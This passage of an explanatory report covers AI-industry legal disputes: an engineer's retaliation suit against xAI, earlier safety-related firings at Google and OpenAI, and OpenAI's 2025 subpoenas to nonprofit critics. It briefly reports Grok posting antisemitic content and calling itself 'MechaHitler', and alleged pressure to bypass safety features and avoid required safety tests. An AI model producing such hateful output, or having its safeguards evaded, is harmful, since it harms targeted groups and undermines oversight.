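Kim alleges that Ba rejected his proposals, told him "AI safety is useless" and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its release. On 8 July 2025, the day before Musk announced Grok 4, Grok published antisemitic posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". These public posts are independent evidence for Kim's claim that Grok had serious problems, but they do not show why Ba fired him two months later.

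Kim says Ba dismissed him on Monday, 15 September, the week he and Hendrycks had planned to present their work to xAI's leaders. By his account, Ba took him to an interview room and said that the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, but Ba made Kim end the call and told him he was fired. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba again that night and Ba had kept changing his reason.

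Kim also claims that xAI wanted to stop his equity from vesting. Dismissal would have been a simpler way to do that than an exit agreement like OpenAI's, because it normally cancels unvested equity without anyone signing anything. His lawyers do not say how much he lost.

### The strengths and weaknesses of his case

The timing helps Kim, because Ba fired him three days after he briefed Musk, well within the 90 days. But Kim had been complaining for nine months by then, and had moved full-time to the safety team in July. xAI could ask why it would tolerate his complaints for so long and then punish him for them. Kim answers that the presentation would have put his findings before the company's leadership.

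A change in an employer's explanation can be strong evidence that it is hiding the real reason. Here the evidence depends heavily on Hendrycks, who spoke to Ba twice that day. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before he sued. A jury would have to allow for that connection, though it does not make his account false. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight also writes that Ba made and withdrew "a series of false accusations" when he fired Kim, but does not specify any.

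xAI could also blame a personal feud. Kim says that Musk told him, at their meeting on 12 September, that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric the company used to evaluate its models. A manager who fires a subordinate out of wounded pride has not necessarily broken the law. If Ba was angry because Kim was reporting legal violations to Musk, however, then it was retaliation, and a jury would have to tell the two apart.

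Kim must also show that the law protected his complaints. His lawyers cite a federal ban on distributing information about weapons, but it applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime, which is hard to show for a chatbot with millions of users. They also cite a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI, which reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company can break. Their consumer-protection argument looks stronger, because Kim says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe and unbiased, and he only has to show that this belief was reasonable. His written report to the legal department is probably his best evidence of a protected complaint.

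Kim claims that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid safety tests that European Union law required, until Musk intervened. If true, this would matter a great deal outside this case, and outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the breach. But Kim's lawyers do not say that he reported it at the time, so the allegation is better evidence of Ba's attitude to safety than of retaliation.

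### The companies' response and the state of the case

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, is also a defendant. Neither company immediately responded to questions about the lawsuit from Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. He is asking for lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress and punitive damages, but does not specifically ask for his job back.

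The dispute reached the New York City Council. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to a hearing on 5 October, but Musk's company did not. After a subpoena, it sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government relations manager, to a second hearing on 16 October.

Kim also testified that day. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he repeated his main claims and said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. When council members asked Castillo Madrid about Kim's dismissal, she replied, "I do not know about that incident." Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. That accusation may be wrong, since a government relations manager may well know nothing about how one engineer lost his job a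 year earlier, though the lawsuit had been in the news for four months by then.

No court appears to have ruled on any of Kim's claims, and neither company appears to have explained publicly why xAI dismissed him. The only reason on record, that the project was "not working out", comes from Kim.

The public may never hear the evidence if Kim's case goes to private arbitration. OpenAI (2025) told a court that a former xAI finance executive had filed an arbitration demand against xAI. In November 2026 a federal appeals court allowed eight former SpaceX employees, who say they were fired for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts, to sue in open court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. A federal law lets people keep sexual harassment disputes out of arbitration, but it would not help someone who had complained about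 bombs and biased chatbots. Kim has demanded a jury trial, and his lawyers do not mention any arbitration agreement.

### Earlier dismissals at Google and OpenAI

In late 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw a research paper on the ethics of language software that the company had helped to develop. She then wrote to an internal mailing list that Google was silencing her and other underrepresented employees. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, because she had set conditions for staying and it declined to meet them. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, reports that nearly 6,000 people, including 2,700 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her.

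Mitchell defended Gebru in public. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network, saying that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with outside accounts. It dismissed her the next month for breaking its conduct and security rules. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment. News reports at the time said she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

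Both accounts could be true. An employee who expects to need proof of retaliation has a strong incentive to copy documents while they still have access, but copying them may break security rules and give the company a separate reason to dismiss them. Kim says xAI took his laptop and cut off his access on the evening Ba fired him. If so, he could not have waited until after his dismissal to copy documents. Discovery gives him another way to get them, but he had to sue to use it.

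OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against theft by foreign spies, and shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

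Aschenbrenner acknowledged sending a planning document to three outside researchers for feedback, but said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. Even if his account is correct and OpenAI did punish him for the memo, the law may have offered him little protection, because he would still have had to show that he reasonably thought the poor security was illegal.

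The reason for a more recent firing at OpenAI is also disputed. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president in charge of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI cited alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague, which Beiermeister denied, and said the departure was unrelated to any concern Beiermeister had raised. The news coverage does not establish which account is right.

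### Trade-secret lawsuits against departing staff

In October 2026, lawyers told Law360 that AI companies were turning to trade-secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes this to fierce competition for engineers and the relative lack of other legal protection for AI technology. California also makes it very hard to stop staff from joining a rival, so a company there may have few other ways to protect what departing employees know.

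These suits mostly concern rivals rather than critics. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li downloaded source code after accepting a job at OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026 and did not let xAI revise its complaint again. The alleged downloading was still a legitimate concern, and Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* describes similar allegations against several former xAI employees.

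OpenAI argued that xAI wanted to "bully and threaten" former employees and discourage others from leaving. It complained that xAI had named some former employees without accusing them of wrongdoing. As the defendant, OpenAI had reason to describe the case this way, but a lawsuit can frighten employees even if the company suing sincerely wants to protect its code.

The finance executive who went to arbitration comes closest to being a whistleblower in these cases. xAI accused him, without naming him, of a "corrupt bargain" to use its secrets for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI replied that he left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity at xAI, and that he had no contact with OpenAI until weeks later. His complaint was not about AI safety, xAI did not sue him in that case, and OpenAI's account remains an allegation.

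None of the lawsuits described here targeted someone for revealing a safety problem to the public or the authorities. But there are only a few of them, and a company might silence a former employee with a lawyer's letter that nobody else sees.

A trade secret suit would be possible in principle. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A report showing that a model failed 30 of 100 safety tests might qualify if it also revealed how the company runs its tests or which training methods had not worked. A bare statement that the company skipped the tests would be much harder to call a trade secret, since a competitor could do little with it.

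The company could still sue for breach of an NDA, which can cover far more than trade secrets. If the NDA defined confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement did, a former employee who told a journalist that only two people had tested a model might have to defend the disclosure in court or arbitration.

An engineer who is sued might win, but defending a lawsuit is expensive. OpenAI sought $1 million in legal fees from xAI for a case that never reached trial. Few engineers could risk a bill of even $100,000 to publish one fact about a former employer, and they cannot know in advance whether the company will sue.

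## What OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas demanded from nonprofits

A company can sue former staff for breaking an NDA, but its outside critics usually haven't signed one. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics in its court fight with Elon Musk, who had sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. On 9 April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against him in the federal court in Oakland, California. In August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to face those claims, which concerned his press statements, social media posts and legal claims against the company, according to Malay Mail (2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to ask who had been helping him.

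### How a third-party subpoena works

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these demands. A subpoena carries a court's name and has legal force, but no judge has to read it first. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Comparison of Prior Federal Civil Rule 45*, the court clerk must sign a blank subpoena for any party who asks, and the party fills it in. A lawyer in the case can also issue and sign one directly. The lawyer therefore decides what to demand, subject to a general duty not to impose undue burden or expense.

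Any adult who is not a party to the case may then deliver the subpoena. Courts disagree about whether serving it by mail is sufficient, so lawyers often send someone to deliver it in person, which can take several attempts. In the same lawsuit, Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former OpenAI executive in person before the judge allowed delivery by FedEx (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*).

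The recipient can then object in writing. According to Justia's *Rule 45*, the objection is due within 14 days of service or by the deadline for producing the documents, whichever comes first. The recipient sends it to the lawyer who sent the subpoena and does not need to file anything in court. Once the lawyer receives it, the recipient can withhold the disputed documents unless the sender obtains a court order compelling their production.

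A recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. This takes more work than a letter of objection, and Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* notes that courts typically expect the motion before the compliance date. A letter is not enough for a subpoena that demands testimony, but the requests OpenAI has published were for documents, so its critics could use one.

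If a judge orders someone outside the lawsuit to produce documents, the order must protect that person from significant expense. A subpoena recipient must object first to keep this protection, according to an article that U.S. Courts quotes. A nonprofit that complies without objecting may therefore have to pay for the search itself.

A recipient who knows the rules can stop the process, at least temporarily, with one letter. Someone who has never seen a subpoena may not know this, and a court can hold a person in contempt for disobeying a subpoena without an adequate excuse.

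### The seven recipients

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) gives the fullest list of subpoena recipients. Public accounts do not make clear when some of the subpoenas were served.

| Recipient | What it had done about OpenAI | When OpenAI served it |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Criticised the restructuring, worked on SB 53 and filed a brief in Musk's case | Early August 2025 |
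| The Midas Project | Co-published "The OpenAI Files" and organised an open letter about the restructuring | 19 August 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Graded OpenAI and its rivals on safety | August 2025 (its president); 2 October 2025 (the institute) |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets | By October 2025 |
| Ekō | Criticised the restructuring | By October 2025 |
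| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Criticised the restructuring | By October 2025 |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Supported a state bill that could have blocked the restructuring | OpenAI tried to serve it before its July 2025 complaint |

Only Encode had taken any part in the lawsuit. It had supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, a filing that lets an outsider address the court without becoming a party. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that a third party that inserts itself into a lawsuit is subject to standard legal processes. That reason doesn't cover the other six, for which Kwon cited their campaigns against the restructuring and the possibility that Musk was behind them.

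The San Francisco Foundation's campaign had been public for months. In January 2025 it wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on behalf of foundations and nonprofits in the state (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, 2025). On 10 April more than fifty organisations petitioned Bonta to halt OpenAI's conversion, estimating that up to $300 billion in charitable assets was at stake (Economic Security Project, *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta*, 2025).

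Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that its staff had also met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena. She said they asked about the conversion and told OpenAI that the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI later said it was asking about such a relationship. By Bell's account, the foundation had already denied having one, though OpenAI did not have to accept the denial.

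### The nine requests to Nathan Calvin

Encode had three full-time employees. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one addressed personally to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Press coverage in September described only questions about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Calvin said those questions were easy to answer because no relevant documents existed.

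The rest became public on 10 October, after the governor had signed SB 53. Calvin, who had kept quiet until then to avoid distracting from the bill, wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about the bill. Kwon replied by posting all nine requests so that people could "judge for themselves what this was really focused on". The blogger Zvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*.

Six of the nine dealt with Musk, Meta or an attempt to buy OpenAI:

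- Request 1 asked about any part that Musk or his companies had played in founding Encode.
- Request 2 covered coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
- Request 3 asked for all communications with those same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
- Request 4 covered donations, loans or investments from Musk, direct or indirect, including any that were only under consideration.
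- Request 8 asked about Musk's involvement in "An Open Letter to OpenAI".
- Request 9 covered the bid for OpenAI in February 2025, or any other bid for the company.

The subpoenas mentioned Meta because of Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, according to a court filing described by Fortune (2025).

Most of these six requests were reasonably focused, and a group with no link to Musk could answer several with "none". The first was unlikely to turn up anything. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

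Requests 2 and 3 were broader than they first appear because they also named the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had some grounds for including the institute, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. But the institute and Encode both work on AI policy, so they had ordinary reasons to talk. If Calvin had emailed someone at the institute to complain about OpenAI's safety testing, request 3 would have covered the email even if Musk knew nothing about it.

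Request 5 sought documents "sufficient to show" all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution. This was less demanding than a request for "all documents", since a single spreadsheet might have satisfied it. Request 4 already covered money from Musk, so request 5 mainly added the names of the other funders. OpenAI could argue that it needed the full list to identify any donor passing on a rival's money. But the list would also have exposed donors with no connection to any rival, which is the kind of disclosure that associational privilege exists to limit.

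Request 6 covered all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it, and did not mention Musk. OpenAI had its own records on this subject, as Zvi points out. It lacked its critics' records, such as draft articles, notes of calls with former employees, emails to journalists and plans for the next petition. For a group campaigning about the restructuring, this one request could cover most of a year's work.

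In Request 7, which caused the most anger, OpenAI demanded "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any about Musk's involvement. The bill had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Calvin said the request meant his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon responded that "all" is standard language, which lawyers on each side negotiate to narrow. Discovery often works that way, but the request had another problem. The part about Musk follows the word "including", so it is an example and does not limit the request. If Calvin had 1,000 emails about SB 53 and three of them mentioned Musk, request 7 covered all 1,000. OpenAI's lawyers could have requested only those three by dropping the first half of the sentence.

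The request was more sensitive because in August the legislature was still debating SB 53 and OpenAI was lobbying over its contents. Goldman describes a letter from OpenAI urging the governor's office to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. Kwon maintained that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. On either account, full compliance with request 7 would have shown OpenAI what some of the bill's main supporters were telling lawmakers while the text could still change.

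### What OpenAI asked the other groups

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that took in less than $75,000 in the previous year. He too received two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the organisation. Kwon published the one addressed to Johnston and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53.

The subpoena to The Midas Project was otherwise much like Calvin's. Zvi found that it included narrower requests about Musk and Meta, but also demanded all of the group's funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure. It also asked for documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money. Instead, he wrote, OpenAI had in effect asked him to name everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional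 staff, allied groups, former OpenAI employees and ordinary citizens.

The demand about governance was probably more intrusive for Johnston than for Calvin, although the wording was similar. "The OpenAI Files" drew on confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, according to Field. The Midas Project also held private information from the open letter about its more than 10,000 signatories. If Johnston had complied fully, OpenAI could have learned which of its former staff had talked. Those people might still have been bound by NDAs, and some might have held equity they could sell only with the company's cooperation.

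A judge can restrict who sees documents from discovery, for instance by limiting them to the lawyers, but people outside a case sometimes get access to its evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026) reports that this happened to OpenAI in May 2026, when the plaintiffs in a separate copyright case won access to the transcripts of Sam Altman's and Greg Brockman's pretrial testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

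Less is public about the remaining subpoenas:

- **San Francisco Foundation:** Bell said there were a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, followed by a request for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. She called it "clearly a fishing expedition" to find out the foundation's strategy.
- **Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology:** OpenAI reportedly asked for all documents about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The other was AB 501, which would have blocked OpenAI's conversion before lawmakers amended it, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.
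- **Future of Life Institute:** Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, described its subpoenas as "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.
- **Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity:** OpenAI wanted to know about its funding and any connections to Musk.

The request about AB 501 is easier to defend than the one about SB 1047. AB 501 was meant to stop OpenAI's restructuring, which was also one aim of Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI could at least suspect that he was behind the bill. SB 1047 concerned the safety of large AI models and had been vetoed almost a year before the subpoenas.

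These descriptions come mostly from the recipients, who had reason to stress the worst parts. But the two sets of demands that Kwon made public support their main point, that the subpoenas went well beyond Musk. Both covered every funder and everything about OpenAI's governance.

### A deputy at the door

A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to Calvin's door on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin told Field he was very surprised.

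After checking with OpenAI's outside law firm, Kwon wrote that the firm had used its standard vendor and that deputies quite commonly work part-time as process servers. He had also heard that the server called Calvin in advance to arrange a time, so the visit "should not have been a surprise". Calvin's story about the fist bump suggests that he was surprised. He may have missed the call or been left unsure what to expect, but this is unclear from the public accounts.

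Johnston was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received both subpoenas by email.

Home delivery is normal when a subpoena names an individual, so neither visit shows that OpenAI was trying to frighten anyone. But its lawyers chose to name individuals. A subpoena to an organisation generally reaches the work files its staff keep, while also naming Calvin made it harder to argue that his personal phone and email were off limits. In Johnston's case, the second subpoena could have added very little, since he said the two were identical and he was the only staff member.

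Calvin was Encode's lawyer, so attorney-client privilege would have protected some of his messages. Rule 45 requires anyone who withholds documents as privileged to describe them, which can mean going through the messages one at a time.

### Encode's objection

Encode replied in writing that it would not hand over any documents, because Musk did not fund it. Calvin said the reply also explained why Encode would not provide its private communications. He told Goldman in October that OpenAI had "not said anything since".

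Kwon described more contact than that, writing that the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond about others. Both versions could be accurate if those exchanges took place before or alongside the objection and OpenAI then went silent. In both accounts, OpenAI did not ask a court to enforce the requests. Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," and added that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered.

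OpenAI behaved differently towards Meta, which also resisted a demand for documents, and asked the judge for an order, according to TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs* (2025). *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had ruled against OpenAI for the time being, postponing discovery about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it.

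That ruling probably made request 9 to Calvin and some of the questions about Meta pointless for the moment. But it was about the bid, so it does not obviously explain why OpenAI stopped pursuing its requests about Encode's funders and SB 53. The lawyers may have expected to lose, particularly as the court had criticised the breadth of OpenAI's discovery. They may also have decided that a three-person nonprofit was not worth the effort. Because OpenAI never filed a motion against Encode, no judge had to decide whether those nine requests were proper.

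OpenAI served its subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, only eight days before Kwon announced the end of discovery. The standard 14 days for an objection would not yet have passed, and even with full cooperation the institute would have had about a week to search its records.

Johnston found a lawyer, who told him he did not have to produce everything. By late October he had not handed over the full set of documents, though it is unclear whether he provided some. The other groups have not given comparable accounts of how they responded.

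### Complaints against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI went further against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had backed AB 501, than against the others. In May 2025, Politico (2025) obtained a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, suggested that CANI was echoing Musk's court arguments. O'Leary had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, so her letter was likely to get attention in Sacramento. CANI denied that Musk financed it.

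OpenAI then tried to subpoena the group about its funding. In July, the company also filed a complaint with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance rules. OpenAI alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and hidden ties to Musk, and asked for an immediate investigation, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

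Unlike a subpoena, a complaint like this would not have given OpenAI CANI's files. The commission would have decided whether to investigate, and it can fine a group up to $5,000 for each violation. California requires many organisations that lobby to disclose their spending, and voters have a fair interest in knowing whether a billionaire is secretly paying for a bill aimed at his competitor. If OpenAI had real evidence of that, the commission was a sensible place to take it.

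The Decoder quotes O'Leary as saying OpenAI wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and to know whether their backers held stakes in competitors. She accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on the question.

By July, lawmakers had amended AB 501 so that it no longer threatened the restructuring. The complaint was too late to affect that bill, though it could still expose past violations or discourage a second attempt. The commission's decision does not appear to be public, and the accusation that Musk secretly backed CANI remains unproven.

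## Were the subpoenas legitimate fact-finding or intimidation?

OpenAI had a good reason to ask its critics about Elon Musk, but some of its requests went far beyond what that reason justified. It is harder to tell whether the company also meant to frighten them. No judge appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas, and OpenAI has not explained why its lawyers drafted them as they did.

### Jason Kwon's defence

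Kwon, whose signature was on OpenAI's 2024 termination letter, defended the subpoenas in two posts on X that Zvi reproduces. He first addressed the lawsuit, saying that Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was trying to damage OpenAI "for his own financial benefit".

Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon applied the same reasoning to the other groups, which he said had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He described some, such as The Midas Project, as "suddenly newly formed".

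He called the subpoenas a routine step that assigned no fault and carried no penalty. He said a group with no relevant information could say so, and the lawyers on each side would negotiate to narrow any wording that was too broad.

Kwon could have made a stronger case than this. Musk had privately looked for allies when he approached Zuckerberg about his bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent, as Fortune (2026) reports. Since Meta is one of OpenAI's biggest rivals, OpenAI had some reason to wonder who else Musk had approached.

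OpenAI also subpoenaed Meta on 18 June, according to Quartz, several weeks before it subpoenaed Encode. OpenAI could hardly have expected to intimidate Meta with a demand for documents. It was therefore pursuing its theory about Musk's allies before it turned to the nonprofits, which suggests that the theory was more than an excuse.

Proof of secret payments from Musk could also have helped OpenAI in court. In its counterclaims, the company had accused him of a campaign of harassment. If he was paying groups that presented themselves as independent, the payments would have been evidence of that campaign, and he would have had little reason to disclose them voluntarily.

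### What the critics answered

The most detailed reply came from Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later joined several of the subpoenaed groups in opposing the restructuring. In posts that Zvi also reproduces, Page argued that filing an amicus brief does not make a nonprofit a party to a lawsuit, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena one for doing so. He joked that Delaware's attorney general must have a subpoena coming too, since she had filed an amicus brief in the same case.

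Page also said that Encode's brief included information about its funding. This does not necessarily contradict Kwon, because a group can disclose who paid for a brief without naming all its donors.

Encode's brief could not explain the other subpoenas. According to Page, the common factor among Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was their opposition to the restructuring, and all four had publicly criticised Musk.

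Opposing the restructuring was weak evidence of a link to Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that most people in the AI safety community were sceptical of the restructuring. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 5 percent chance that Musk was funding a particular safety group. Suppose every group he funded would oppose the restructuring, as would 80 percent of the groups he did not fund. Learning that the group opposed it should then raise OpenAI's estimate only to about 6 percent.

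James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links looked speculative. He was also concerned that the groups would have to search their records extensively and pay lawyers to respond, and that asking a court to cancel the subpoenas would be just as expensive. He thought Kwon's approach might be appropriate between giants such as X and OpenAI, but called it "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

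Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Those fees also weaken Kwon's point about negotiation. A broad first demand may do little harm when both sides have lawyers on staff, but a one-person nonprofit has to hire a lawyer before it can negotiate.

Other critics focused on the timing. Calvin objected that OpenAI had demanded his communications about SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Johnston's suspicion that the company wanted to bury his group in paperwork in the "critical weeks" before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring.

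The subpoenas may have overlapped with the two attorneys general's review only because of the court's timetable. OpenAI filed its counterclaims in April 2025 and discovery had closed by 10 October, so its lawyers had to send any subpoenas about the counterclaims in between. But the timetable does not explain why OpenAI asked about SB 53.

One of the critics, Joshua Achiam, was still at OpenAI as its head of mission alignment. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and did not give his opinion of SB 53. But he thought OpenAI could fight Musk over matters that were already public, and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

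Achiam compared the episode with the 2024 dispute over exit agreements, when the company had reassured him by quickly correcting its mistake. This time, Kwon conceded nothing. Achiam did not say the subpoenas were illegal or claim to know why OpenAI had sent them. His objection is persuasive mainly because he accepted much of OpenAI's view of Musk and had more to lose than to gain by speaking.

### Relevance and proportionality

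Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to information relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider how much is at stake, how important the evidence is, each side's resources, who can most easily get the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

The standard for relevance is low. In *Agrawal v. Musk*, a lawsuit by former Twitter executives in the same federal district, Musk's side objected that searching for the word "Twitter" would turn up many irrelevant messages. The court ordered the search anyway. But Musk was a defendant in that case, and judges are generally more protective of people outside a lawsuit.

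OpenAI's counterclaims gave it the clearest grounds for asking about Musk's allies. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers struck out 16 of OpenAI's defences in July 2025, which left it fewer to rely on. Musk had argued that the 16 lacked both legal authority and factual allegations.

The demand for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance was of borderline relevance, because Musk was suing over the company's structure. But his case depended largely on what he and OpenAI's other founders had told each other years earlier. Emails between campaigners in 2025 would reveal very little about that, and Encode would have had to search most of its recent work to find them. The request was therefore much harder to justify as proportionate than as relevant.

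OpenAI could also have asked Musk for records of his own payments. Fortune reported that Meta made a similar argument when it resisted its subpoena, saying that OpenAI should get documents about the takeover bid from the bid's participants. But someone who hides a donation behind an intermediary may not hand over the evidence, so it was reasonable to check with the nonprofits as well. OpenAI could have done so by asking each group for a sworn statement that it had received no money from Musk, directly or indirectly, without asking who its other donors were.

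### What the judge criticised in August 2025

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. The judge did criticize that conduct, but readers could easily infer too much from the criticism.

On 9 July, the court treated discovery about Musk's bid as relevant, and OpenAI relied on that order when it asked the court to make Meta produce documents. In August, according to Field, the judge reconsidered after seeing how much discovery OpenAI "is attempting to drive through this opening". This appears to be the ruling that Koenig reported as postponing discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it.

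Neither report mentions a decision on the nonprofits' subpoenas. The judge ruled that the subject of the bid had to wait, but did not find it irrelevant to the whole case. According to Malay Mail, Musk's lawyers had argued only that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase.

The order therefore supports the critics indirectly. It shows that a judge thought OpenAI's lawyers were stretching a limited permission too far, in the same month they served Encode and The Midas Project. It does not show that the court considered the demands about SB 53 or the groups' donors improper.

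### Associational privilege

A request can meet the ordinary test of relevance and still violate the First Amendment. The principle goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the state tried to make the civil rights organisation hand over its membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the organisation could keep the lists private.

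*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the leading case on discovery in California's federal courts, arose from Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. Two couples challenged the ban and demanded its supporters' internal campaign communications. Judge Fisher wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that anyone seeking such material must show a need that outweighs the harm to people's freedom to associate. The couples had not shown this, so the court blocked the demand.

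Courts apply the privilege in two steps. The group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, and written statements from those involved can be enough. The side seeking the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. This standard is much higher than Rule 26's. In *Feldman v AZ* (2017), a federal judge in Arizona cited the Proposition 8 decision when refusing to order the discovery that state officials wanted in an election case.

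OpenAI's demand for all of Encode's funders would probably have failed this test. The Supreme Court strengthened protection for donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* in 2021, when it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The state had a real interest in catching fraud, but the Court found that collecting names from every charity was not narrowly tailored to that purpose. OpenAI's request had a similar flaw, because it would have exposed every donor to identify one of them.

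*Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*, a later order in the Proposition 8 case, quotes the appeals court as limiting the privilege to "private, internal campaign communications concerning the formulation of campaign strategy and messages" among a core group. That group can include people from more than one organisation, so the privilege might cover Encode's planning with its allies. Calvin's emails to a legislator's office and Johnston's conversations with former OpenAI employees would be harder to bring under the privilege, so the two men would have had to rely more on objections about relevance and burden.

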